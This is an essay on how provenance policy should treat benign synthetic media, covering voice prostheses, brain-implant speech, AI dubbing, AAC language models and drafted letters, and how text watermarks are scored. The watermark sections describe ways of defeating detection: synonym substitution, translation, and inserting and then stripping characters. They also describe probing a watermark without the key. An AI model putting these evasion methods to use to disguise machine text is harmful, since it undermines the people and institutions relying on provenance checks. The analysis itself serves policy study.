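# Legitimate AI-Generated Content and How Provenance Policy Should Treat It

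## Synthetic media, deception and the tools of provenance policy

Synthetic media are text, sound, images or video that generative AI has wholly or partly produced or altered. Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it reached its present form. Provenance policy consists of the laws, technical standards and platform rules that make this information available, mostly so that people can tell AI-made content from the rest. The main worry behind it is deception, such as a fake recording of a politician or a cloned voice used in fraud. But much synthetic media deceives no one, and the policy has to deal with that too.

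Motor neurone disease (MND) is a degenerative illness that weakens the muscles, often including those of the mouth and throat. Eight in ten people with it have trouble with their voice after diagnosis, according to an MND Association figure in the newspaper Dawn (2025). *Councillor with Motor Neurone Disease uses AI to speak again* (Barber, 2026) reports that Nick Varley, a councillor in the English town of Sevenoaks, noticed a slight slur in his speech at a council meeting and was diagnosed nine months later. He now takes part in meetings through a voice clone, which is synthetic speech built to sound like a particular person. His clone is based on recordings of his own voice, according to eWEEK's *MND Diagnosis Leads UK Councillor to AI Voice Solution* (2026). On 13 October 2026 Jane Campbell, a British parliamentarian with a degenerative disease, became the first person to give a speech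 in Parliament in an AI-generated voice, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Pour la première fois, l'IA aide une parlementaire britannique* (2026). People who use such voices tend to describe more than convenience. In the MND Association's *June 2026 Special Days* (2026), a former consultant called Mike, who ran courses and conferences for a living, describes cloning his voice to reclaim part of his identity.

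The second case is a speech dubbed into another language. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how software transcribes the speech, translates the text, generates a spoken version of the translation and adds it to the video as an alternative soundtrack, without a human translator or voice actor. YouTube, Meta and Prime Video run versions of this, and AI dubbing reaches about six million viewers a day. The synthetic voice is often a clone of the original speaker's, so someone who gave a talk in Portuguese seems to be giving it in Korean.

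The third case involves only text. A tenant asks a language model to draft a complaint to the landlord, reads the draft, changes a line or two and signs it. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication, in which a computational agent modifies or generates messages on behalf of a communicator. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) distinguishes how much the system changes a message from how much control the user keeps over the changes. Control probably matters more for honesty, because tenants may not know what a letter commits them to if software rewrites it without their seeing the result.

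### Four questions behind one notice

A notice reading "AI-generated" covers only how the content came to exist, not who is speaking, whether that person means it, or whether it is true. Even as a description of origin it is crude, since it could apply both to a recording with the background noise cleaned up and to a wholly invented scene. Sekwenz (2026) argues in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that the useful test is whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", and lists beauty filters, AI-generated captions and extended backgrounds among the borderline cases. Small changes in a label's wording also change which question readers think it answers. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants in earlier research correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI-made content, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone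 intended to mislead them.

The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the animator, who physically produces an utterance, from the author, who composes the words, and the principal, whose position the words represent and who is accountable for them. When a politician delivers a speechwriter's text, the politician is the animator and principal, and the speechwriter is the author. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) extends this scheme to AI-assisted writing, where a model can do much of the composing while a human remains the principal by deciding what to keep and taking responsibility for it.

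The three cases divide these roles differently. Varley is author and principal, and a machine animates his words in his voice. In the dubbed speech, the speaker is still the principal, but the software chose the words the foreign audience hears and produced the sound. The tenant is the principal of a letter that a model largely wrote. An essay from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, describes synthetic speech as a kind of ventriloquism in which the human disappears twice, as author and then as speaker. That seems right for an anonymous synthetic narrator reading machine-written text, but it is wrong for Varley, whose words and voice are both his own.

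A speaker's sincerity does not depend on the tools used. In *How to do things with deepfakes*, Roberts (2023) draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who held that an insincere promise is still a promise, though a defective one. Roberts points out that recorded speech can be insincere in the same way as speech in person. A handwritten apology can be insincere, and someone who struggles with written English may mean every line of an apology that a model drafted.

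Provenance technology, by design, does not assess whether content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these technologies, that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". It lets a reader confirm who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the reader must still decide whether to trust that party.

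### What counts as deception

A dictionary definition of deceiving is "to cause to believe what is false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats this as too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as deceiving. It would also count a woman who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a man who assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore require deceiving to be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. On the traditional definition deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, so a fake that fools nobody does not deceive. It does not require a statement or a falsehood, since a person can deceive by wearing a police uniform or by making a true remark that implies something false.

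Intention is hard to use in policy because a regulator or platform sees the content and some of its effects, but seldom knows what the poster intended. A viewer who acts on a fake also loses just as much if the friend who forwarded it believed it. A workable definition therefore leaves intention to the question of blame and adds a condition about stakes. Under this definition, content deceives when it causes a false belief that its audience relies on, meaning that they do something because of it, such as paying an invoice or awarding a grade.

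The reliance condition is most useful where someone stays silent. The tenant who does not mention the model has told no falsehood, but the landlord may assume that the tenant composed the letter. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that one can deceive by omission, by allowing a person to go on believing something false, while other philosophers hold that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them. The reliance condition avoids much of this dispute, because the landlord needs to know only that the tenant stands behind the complaint and that the roof leaks, and will do nothing differently on learning who chose the wording.

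There are audiences for whom origin does matter, because the origin is what they are relying on.

- **A testimonial.** Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, notes that people depend heavily on say-so: when a credible person reports having seen something, a listener is typically justified in believing it. An invented customer has seen nothing, so a generated testimonial deceives even if the product works exactly as described. *Real Fakes* makes a related point about social bots, which can deceive about their own identity as well as in what they post. A real customer who lets a model tidy the grammar is a different matter, because the experience is still there.
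- **A photograph used as evidence.** Rini argues that recordings serve as a backstop to testimony, in that they regulate what people are prepared to assert. A generated image cannot do this, however accurate it happens to be. The problem is older than AI. Starling Lab (2026) traces it to the 1860s, when courts had to deal with fake double-exposed photographs, and quotes the view that existing rules of evidence do a fairly good job of letting parties challenge forgeries.
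- **A graded essay.** The teacher reads it to find out what the student can do, so a belief about who did the work is the whole basis of the grade. O'Driscoll and McGreal accept that AI complicates assessment, though they think it would be perverse to deprive students of the tools.

Outside such settings, synthetic origin and deception come apart in both directions.

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
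|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | Faked senior executives in a Hong Kong corporate fraud, January 2024 | Varley's cloned voice at a council meeting |
| **Not synthetic** | An authentic photograph of an old flood with a caption placing it in this week's news | A wedding video that the couple play years later |

Provenance rules are aimed at cases like the Hong Kong fraud, which *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* uses to show what deepfake harm looks like in practice. They miss a genuine photograph with a false caption, because a check of the photograph's origin would find nothing wrong. Roberts describes several deceptions of this type. In one, someone presents an old speech as the speaker's current views. In another, a restaurant worker gets a video message from their manager ordering them in for the early shift and forwards it to a colleague, who obeys. Labels on synthetic content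 may even make such deceptions easier. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI labels made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, presumably because they took the missing label as reassurance.

### Four tools

Provenance policy works through four tools, and they differ in who applies them and who reads the result.

Machine-readable marks are signals of AI origin, in the content or attached to it, that software can read. One kind is signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record attached to a file that describes how the file was made. The main standard for it is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. The other kind is the watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself that a matching tool can detect. The company that runs the generating system normally adds these marks automatically. The software that reads them runs either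 on a platform or in a checking tool that a journalist or member of the public opens. Young and colleagues explain that a developer may keep a watermark decoder private, share it with a few trusted parties or publish it.

Disclosure duties are legal obligations to add such marks or to tell people that content came from AI. Legislators write them, AI companies and professional users carry them out, and regulators enforce them. Under the EU's AI Act, as Sekwenz sets out, providers of AI systems must support machine-readable marking, and professional users must disclose deep fakes and some text on matters of public interest. The Act defines deep fakes as lifelike content that would falsely appear authentic. Much of the effect on benign content depends on exemptions. For example, the duty to disclose text does not apply where a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility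 for it.

Visible labels are notices that people can see or hear. An uploader may add one by ticking a box, or a platform may add one after reading a mark. *Unspectacular Feed* adopts Wittenberg and colleagues' distinction between process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how content was made, and harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead.

Detectors are classifiers that guess from the features of content whether AI made it, without relying on a mark. Anyone from a teacher to a forensic examiner can run one, and the person who made the content need not cooperate or even know. Detectors are attractive because malicious users of open-source models will not add marks. But they can miss synthetic content, and they can produce false positives by flagging human-made content as AI-made.

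### A working test of legitimacy

If origin is a poor guide to deception, distinguishing Varley from the Hong Kong fraudsters requires another test. A reasonable working test has four conditions: the person depicted consents, the attribution is true, an accountable speaker stands behind the content, and the audience does not rely on any false belief that the content causes.

Consent matters because synthetic media can wrong people without deceiving anyone. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses a thought experiment by Carl Öhman in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman that nobody else can ever see and that she can never discover. The deepfake misleads nobody and does her no harm in the ordinary sense. Kirkpatrick argues that the man still wrongs her by taking over her authority to decide what others do with her likeness, but concedes that some readers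 will not share this intuition. If the argument is right, a label could not repair the wrong, because it would inform the audience without supplying her consent. de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, likewise gives most weight to whether people would object to how a deepfake portrays them, and also considers whether it deceives viewers and the intent behind it. The working test replaces intent with an accountable speaker because outsiders can rarely check intent.

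True attribution means that the audience is right about whose words these are. Varley's clone meets this standard easily. Dubbing can fail it, because a mistranslation gives the speaker, in their own voice, a sentence they never said in any language. Accountability is separate, since a video correctly credited to an unknown source attributes nothing falsely but leaves nobody to answer for it. The tenant who signs the letter does answer for it, however much of the prose came from a model.

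The last condition is the most contestable. In *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Tobias Flattery argues that even well-meant synthetic media often fall short of honesty. One example is a video in which David Beckham appears to appeal in several languages for an end to malaria. The video did not disclose that it was synthetic, and it misrepresented what Beckham said and could say. Flattery adds that the depicted person's consent often does not make a deepfake honest, and that a notice in the closing credits does little when the makers can foresee that most viewers will miss it. Flattery does not conclude that such a video is always wrong, since other considerations may outweigh honesty.

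The objection is a good one, and reliance answers only part of it. Few viewers of a malaria appeal will act on a belief that Beckham speaks the language, so the video can pass the working test if he agreed to it and stands by the message. A job applicant who submits a similarly dubbed video for a post that requires the language would fail the test.

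## What the machine adds in voice aids, translation and drafted text

Whether content is truthfully attributed, and whether anyone really takes responsibility for it, depends on how the person and the software divided the work. The simplest voice aids only make the person's own words audible. Other systems choose among likely words, translate a sentence into a language the speaker cannot read, or write most of a letter from a one-line request. The more a system adds, the more important it is that the person can check the result and reject it, which some people cannot do.

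### Copying a voice

A voice prosthesis like the one Nick Varley uses has two parts, a cloned voice and an input device, which may be a keyboard, a stylus, a head-controlled mouse or a camera that tracks which letter on the screen the user is looking at. The two are independent, so someone can have an excellent cloned voice and still need several minutes to write a paragraph.

The voice usually comes from recordings. In voice banking, people read out set sentences while they can still speak, and software builds a synthesiser from the recordings. Recording is hard work for someone who is already ill. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who speak through devices. One respondent, an Australian, found it difficult to finish the recordings for Apple's Personal Voice and never used the result because it sounded too American. Newer cloning models need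 much less material. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* describes clones made from brief clinic recordings of patients about to lose much of the tongue to surgery. There were early signs that patients and relatives accepted the voices, but the study did not test whether the voices helped anyone communicate better. For people whose speech was never clear, a method called VocaliD applies the melody of the sounds they can make to a donor's recordings.

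Jennifer Wexton, then a member of the US House of Representatives, had lost much of her speech to progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease. According to ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, she had tried to bank her voice with an Apple program, but the disease had already altered it too much. The company ElevenLabs then cloned her voice from old recordings, mostly of her speeches in Congress. She used the clone on the House floor on 25 July 2024 to mark Disability Pride Month (Washington Examiner, 2024).

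Wexton types her text, rearranges it with a stylus and presses play, so every word is hers. The model supplies the pace, emphasis and feeling. Because it learned from speeches, it makes everything sound "like some big proclamation", which is why her sons dislike it at home. This loses a little meaning, since tone often decides whether a remark is a joke or a complaint. A respondent to Weinberg and colleagues' survey similarly complained of being unable to sound sarcastic. Wexton's team let only three people use the voice, because anyone who could type into the program could speak as her.

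Many people who rely on speech devices have no old recordings to clone. Weinberg and colleagues received 692 responses to their paid survey and kept 53, after removing answers from people outside the community, some of which were AI-generated. Three quarters of the 53 rated it important that their voice reflect their cultural identity, but 57% rated personalising it as difficult. The sample is small and mostly American, so the percentages are rough. The interviews with six users are more informative. A Black man from the United States said that his device sounded like "a white man and a robot", and chose a generated voice that reminded him of his late stepfather. An Argentine man had spoken for years through a stock Mexican voice called Rodrigo. When he sent friends clips of a new Argentine voice, they told him it was not him.

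For the Argentine man, a stock voice that thousands of others may use had become the authentic one. Users also depend on the company that runs the synthesiser. Tobias Weinberg, the study's lead author and a device user for more than 13 years, had carefully refined an Argentine voice of his own, but after ElevenLabs updated its model, the voice sometimes changed accent mid-sentence.

Software can also take the person's own unclear speech as input. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* reports on a program trained on one woman's speech after a stroke. It recognised 73% of her words, against 57% for rehabilitation professionals who knew her, but the test covered only 13 words. A therapist who is unsure of a word can ask her to repeat it, while a program that picks the wrong word may say it aloud clearly.

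### From brain signals to speech

Brain implants can remove the need to type. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, can lose control of the mouth and throat. When they try to speak, the part of the brain that controls those muscles still produces signals. Surgeons place electrodes there, and researchers train software to match patterns in these signals to speech.

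Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man who used such a system at home for more than 3,800 hours. He is Casey Harrell, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), and he worked full-time throughout. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the signals from 256 electrodes into probabilities for the sounds of American English. A language model, which captures how words tend to follow one another, then finds the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When Harrell finishes, a larger language model re-ranks the candidate sentences. The text appears on a screen, where he can correct it with his eyes or a cursor, and a synthesiser matched to his old voice can read it aloud.

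Harrell averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about six on his earlier head-controlled mouse. When he copied sentences from a screen, the latest version got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as exactly right and 26% as mostly right, corrected another 13%, and marked the remaining 8% or so as wrong. He graded strictly, down to a missing plural, and often ran several sentences together, which made a perfect score less likely. Still, his ratings from everyday use are a better guide to what his family and colleagues get.

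The errors differ from those of slurred speech because the language model turns uncertain signals into real words. One sentence that Harrell rated "mostly correct" read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A stranger could not tell which part was wrong, and might not notice an error at all. Harrell can spot such errors because he knows what he was trying to say and can read the screen.

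Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the same university worked with Harrell on a different design, described in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025). It converts brain activity directly into sound and also decodes intonation, so he could stress a word, turn a statement into a question and sing short melodies. He could also say words that were new to the system. In UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS ‘speak’ in real time*, senior author Sergey Stavisky compares the text-based approach to text messaging and this one to a voice call, in which the user can interrupt. Errors here are more likely to produce unclear sound than a fluent but wrong sentence, which makes the speech harder to follow but lets listeners know when they have missed something.

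A third system serves Ann, a woman with severe paralysis who cannot speak. In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues recorded from the surface of her brain while she silently attempted sentences. Because she could not produce any speech for the software to learn from, they generated the target audio with a text-to-speech model and shaped the output to resemble her voice before her injury. Cho told Ellery, who wrote the University of California's account of the study, that the decoding happens after the person has decided what to say and which words to use. If so, Ann is still fully the author of her words, although a machine produces all of the sound.

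| System | Route | Delay | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell, text (2026) | Brain signals to words, then optional synthetic voice | Typically 1.8 seconds after he finishes, with the newer decoder | 56 words a minute; 53% of his own sentences exactly right |
| Harrell, direct voice (2025) | Brain signals to sound | One-fortieth of a second | Listeners understood almost 60% of words, against 4% without the implant |
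| Ann, streaming voice (2025) | Brain signals to sound | First sound within 1 second of the attempt | As accurate as the team's earlier system, which took about 8 seconds a sentence |

The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that a 58-year-old trained singer with ALS produced a musical scale through an implant. An AI-generated summary above the article says a reanalysis put intelligibility for the male participant at 94%, but that figure should be treated with caution until the researchers publish it in full. Paradromics (2026), which makes a fully implanted device, announced that its first user had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone. Each of these systems has so far served only one or two people, so nobody yet knows how well they would work for most patients.

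Two developments are especially relevant to provenance. Stavisky's long-term aim is a voice so natural that listeners would not realise AI had generated it, according to ALS News Today's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*. That would be good for patients, but it is also the property that makes regulators want labels. The other development is the decoding of imagined speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, three people silently imagined sentences, and the software got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. Accuracy will probably improve, but imagining a sentence, unlike attempting to speak, is not a decision to communicate. A system that reads imagined speech therefore needs another way for users to mark what they want others to hear.

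### When the aid proposes the words

Most people who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the methods and devices for people who cannot rely on speech, will not have an implant soon. They compose messages slowly, often at a small fraction of the speed of speech, so a conversation can move on before they finish a joke. Many compensate by answering in one or two words.

Language models offer a way to close the gap. In the simplest case, software predicts the next word, as phone keyboards do. It can also expand a few words into a sentence, so that "coffee, milk, hot" becomes a polite order. At most, the device listens to the other person and composes an entire reply. With each step, the user does less work but also decides less of what the message says.

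Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, asked members of the AAC community at a UK conference about these possibilities. Participants saw many benefits, but they worried about bias in the models and wanted assurance that users would be the real authors of what their devices produced. They broadly supported a code of practice but did not settle what it should contain. This was a single workshop, and the AAC community includes professionals as well as users, so the findings identify concerns but don't establish how common they are.

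*AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) raises a sharper version of the authorship worry by comparing some uses of language models with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a non-speaking person's hand over a keyboard or letter board. Blinded tests showed that the messages came overwhelmingly from the helper, though supporters had believed the technique revealed hidden abilities.

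To show the resemblance, the authors simulated a device that answers by itself. They typed one side of a chat about the rain and a pub crawl planned for Friday into ChatGPT, which produced the other side. The replies were warm and plausible but contained no user's opinions, memories or preferences. In another trial, the prompt listed interests, including Marvel comics and Manchester City football club, and ChatGPT turned them into small talk. If a carer had written that list, the device would present the carer's assumptions about the user as the user's own conversation.

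Griffiths and colleagues accept that not every aid with a language model would become what they call "techno-FC". They give most weight to whether the user understands the message and consciously chooses or helps to build it. Someone who reads three suggestions and picks one has done something that the person in facilitated communication could not reliably do. A fair test would keep the conversation the same, change what the user wants to say, and see whether the message changes too. The automatic replies about the rain would fail, because the user contributes nothing to them. Harrell's implant would pass in most sentences, and word prediction would usually pass, though a tired user may accept a suggestion that is only close to what they meant.

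AAC users sometimes accept wording that is only close to what they would have said. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which users gave up some control over wording to make a humorous comment on time. This is hard to see as a worrying loss of authorship, because a delay would have spoiled the joke more than an unfamiliar adjective did. Weinberg has also tried a language model personalised to himself, and found that it improved fluency and relevance but raised new tensions about authorship. The same review reports that users and practitioners worry AI could make everyone's messages sound similar.

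The case for caution is strongest with children who are still learning language. A therapist may point to a photograph, ask who is in it and how the child felt, and build a story from the answers the child picks out on the device. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a model that immediately produces a polished adult sentence could remove these exchanges, along with the child's chance to work out an opinion. They have not measured this risk, but it is plausible, and children are also the users least able to notice that a sentence is not what they meant.

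### Translation into a language the speaker cannot check

Translation puts competent adults in a similar position. The software produces every word the audience receives from the speaker's finished statement. A speaker who does not know the target language cannot detect a mistake from the result alone.

Text translation usually loses meaning where one language forces a choice that another leaves open. English "you" has to become formal or informal in French, and a Turkish pronoun that covers both "he" and "she" has to become one of them in English. The software must guess, usually picking the most common option, and the reader cannot tell that it guessed. A sender can check the result by translating it back, which catches gross errors but not a slightly rude tone.

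Each stage of AI dubbing can introduce errors. The transcription may get a name wrong or drop a "not". The translation model works only from the transcript, so it repeats the mistake and often loses irony that was audible in the recording. The translated line may then be shortened to fit the time the original took. Some services also alter the speaker's lip movements to match the new words. This doesn't change the message, but it removes a clue that viewers have long used to recognise dubbing.

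Live call translation runs the same stages with no time for review. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, translate calls in a voice resembling the caller's. A German speaker may put the decisive verb at the end of a long sentence, so the software must either wait for it, leaving a silence, or translate early and risk being wrong. Unlike someone watching a dubbed video, a confused listener on a call can ask the speaker to clarify.

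In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, disclosed that the city had been phoning residents with recorded messages in a clone of his voice, in languages including Spanish, Yiddish and Mandarin. He does not speak Mandarin or Yiddish. The calls promoted things like city hiring events and contained no known mistranslations, but Adams said people had stopped him in the street to say they had not known he spoke Mandarin. Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called the practice unethical. Adams replied that he had to reach people in languages they understood.

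Both men had a point. Adams consented, the message was his, and his office answered for it. A Mandarin speaker who heard about a job fair and went to it lost nothing by wrongly believing that the mayor spoke Mandarin. But the calls did cause a false belief about Adams, and he had heard evidence of it from residents. An elected official gains from seeming to have learned a community's language, and some voters might reasonably take it as a sign of commitment to them. If any of them voted on that basis, the calls would fail the reliance condition, even if the translation was accurate. The false impression came from combining the mayor's voice with a language he does not speak, so an ordinary interpreter or a synthetic voice that did not sound like him would not have created it.

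### Degrees of help with writing

The following invented examples show different degrees of writing help for the tenant with the leaking roof.

| Help | What the tenant supplies | What can come out |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | "I will definately pay on Friday" | "I will defiantly pay on Friday" |
| Cleaning up dictation | "It's leaked since, um, March, I think, maybe April" | "It has leaked since March." |
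| Polishing | "You need to fix this roof now" | "I would be grateful if you could look into the roof when convenient." |
| Expanding notes | "roof, third leak, bucket in bedroom" | "This is the third leak, and it has damaged my belongings and my health." |
| Full drafting | "Write to my landlord about the roof" | "Unless you complete repairs within 14 days, I will withhold rent." |

Spelling correction doesn't change who the author is. The software is meant to recover the words the tenant chose, so an error is a misprint, and most readers will treat it as one.

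Dictation clean-up also keeps the tenant's words, except for those it removes as clutter. Removing "um" is harmless, but shortening "I think, maybe April" to "April" turns a doubtful memory into a firm date, which may matter if the dispute reaches court. The tenant is still the author of the cleaned-up statement, even though it is more confident than what they said.

When a model polishes the tenant's letter, it writes part of the wording, while the tenant still decides what the letter is about. But changing the wording can also change the content. Weinberg and colleagues cite research by Abdulhai and others in which AI writing assistance shifted the intended meaning of people's text as well as its style, and work showing that such systems can neutralise features of African American English that people use for self-expression. In the tenant's case, polishing turned a demand into a request,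 and a landlord would be entitled to respond to it as a request.

Expanding notes is a more important change, because the model now adds claims. The tenant never mentioned damaged belongings or poor health. The model adds them because they are plausible in a letter about a leak, and a hurried reader overlooks them for the same reason. They do no harm if the tenant checks the draft and deletes them, but otherwise the letter makes a false statement of fact over the tenant's signature, perhaps without the tenant knowing.

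When a model drafts the whole letter, the tenant supplies only a purpose, and the model chooses the points, the tone and sometimes the threat. The tenant can still be what Goffman calls the principal, the person whose position the words express, but only by reading the letter, understanding that it threatens to withhold rent, and deciding to send it anyway. A tenant who signs it unread is still answerable to the landlord, but the signature is poor evidence of what the tenant means.

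Reading the draft protects some people less than others. Someone who writes English with difficulty has the most to gain from a full draft but may be the least able to notice that "withhold" commits them to something. Asking the model to explain the letter in their first language would help, and so would starting from longer notes. The finished letter doesn't show whether the tenant did any of this, since a letter they weighed line by line can be identical to one they never opened.

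## What watermarks and signed metadata record

A text watermark is part of the wording itself, so a letter carries the same mark whether a tenant reviewed it line by line or never opened it. At best, the mark reflects how much of the wording software chose. Signed metadata can record more detail about how someone made a file, but it is easier to lose.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several candidates would do equally well. Watermarks exploit the random choice among them. In the method described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding words determine a random list of "green" words at each step, which makes up a fixed share γ of the vocabulary. The model makes every green word slightly more likely to be chosen. Because the list keeps changing, readers don't notice the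 model favouring particular words, but a detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

People who write without the key hit green words only by chance, at the rate γ. The detector therefore compares g, the number of green words among T words, with the number that chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green words. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-word count in unmarked text, so z measures how large the surplus is relative to chance variation.

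Suppose the tenant's letter has 200 words, each counted as one token, and γ is 0.25. Unmarked text would contain about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a model wrote the whole letter and 40% of its words are green, g is 80 and z is about 4.9. The 2023 paper uses a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000, so the detector would flag the letter.

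If the tenant wrote half the letter, the tenant's 100 words contain about 25 green ones and the model's 100 contain about 40. Then g is 65 and z is about 2.4, far below the strict threshold. That z would narrowly exceed a looser threshold that allowed 1% false positives. These error rates are approximate, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score produces more false positives than the formula predicts.

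For a text of this length, the expected z is 4.9 times the share of words that the model chose.

| How the tenant produced the 200-word letter | Words the model chose | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it, and the model corrected ten words | 5% | 0.2 |
| Wrote half, and the model wrote the other half | 50% | 2.4 |
| Wrote it in Polish, and the model translated it | 100% | 4.9 |
| Asked for a complaint and signed it unread | 100% | 4.9 |

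The translated letter and the unread letter get the same score, although the tenant thought of every point in the first and possibly none in the second. The score also doesn't depend on whether the writer was allowed to use AI. Two students who use translation software would hand in equally watermarked essays, even if one student's teacher allows the software and the other's bans it.

Even the share of machine-chosen words is hard to recover from the z-score, because the score also grows with the square root of the text's length. An 800-word letter half written by the model scores 4.9, the same as the 200-word letter written entirely by the model. Anyone estimating the share would need to know how strongly the model favoured green words on that subject, and might still be far off. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

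### The text marks now in use

Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026 and has since extended the watermark to older ones. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, the model normally picks between them using a random number. With the watermark, the choice depends instead on a key and a few preceding words, so neither word becomes more common overall.

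OpenAI's method, textGrain, leaves some randomness after the key is applied. Li Xiang, first author of the technical paper on it, gave 樊 (2026) an example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold" after "The weather today is very". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The odds remain even when averaged over all keys, but a detector that has the key in use can check whether the text favors the words that key makes more likely. Li added that the watermark cannot show how much of a passage is human work.

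Both methods work only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the key has nothing to influence. Proofreading leaves little text to mark, because the person wrote nearly all the words. A translation carries the full mark, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic accepts that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

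Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams using Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could leave an AI signature in them. The risk looks small for a light clean-up, since a few corrections barely change the detection score, but it is substantial for a longer translation. EU law exempts standard editing such as grammar correction from marking, as The Next Web (2026) points out, but Anthropic marks all text from its supported models anyway.

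How reliably a text watermark can be detected depends on the text's length, subject and language. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests at a target of 1% false positives. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but in far fewer passages on mathematics. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, a normal length for a letter. When OpenAI translated 500 prompts into the other official EU languages, detection at the standard strength ranged from 69% in Spanish to 42% in Romanian, though OpenAI can strengthen the mark where detection is weak.

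Editing weakens the watermark quickly. Replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token passage with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The likely reason is that the key acts on each word together with the words before it, so one substitution also spoils the signal in the next few. If the key uses four preceding words, replacing one word in ten at random leaves about 59% of positions intact, and replacing one in four leaves about 24%. A person can therefore keep a model's entire argument, change a quarter of the words and usually escape detection, while someone who has a model faithfully translate their own letter and leaves the output unedited will usually be detected.

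Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out how much human editing a watermark can survive in principle. They model edited text as a mixture in which only some positions keep the watermark. Where the model had plenty of choice, detection remains possible as long as the marked share shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the text's length. Ignoring constants, that threshold is about 1% for a 10,000-word text. Where the wording is more predictable, textGrain becomes undetectable after less editing than Gumbel-max, an older method in which the key fully determines each word. They attribute this weakness to OpenAI's design, since another scheme could preserve as much randomness and still be detectable.

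Few people can check for these marks themselves, so a tenant can't tell whether a letter carries one before sending it. OpenAI gives access to its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic offers its detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and educational organisations, and to selected businesses, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

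In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. In each trial, the model copied a sentence containing a number and then picked one of four fruits, to test whether the number shifted the choice. The first ten versions of the test found nothing on a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned version found a shift, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers much more often than others. Under the rules fixed in advance, that made the result inconclusive. An unmarked model from another developer showed a shift of similar size. For now, outsiders have to rely on the company's statements about whether a mark is present.

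### OpenAI's worry about non-native writers

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it used one. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an OpenAI survey in April 2023 found worldwide support for an AI detection tool, by a margin of four to one. The company explained its hesitation in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (OpenAI, 2024). The method was highly accurate, but people could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking the model to put a special character between all the words and then deleting that character. OpenAI's research also suggested that watermarking could affect some groups more than others, for example by stigmatizing people who rely on AI because English is not their first language.

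OpenAI gave no data for this claim, but the way the watermark is scored supports it. Two tenants may contribute exactly the same facts and demands to their letters. The one who writes fluent English needs ten corrections from a model and gets a score near zero, while the one who drafts in Polish and has a model translate the letter gets the highest possible score. The difference in their scores reflects their fluency in English.

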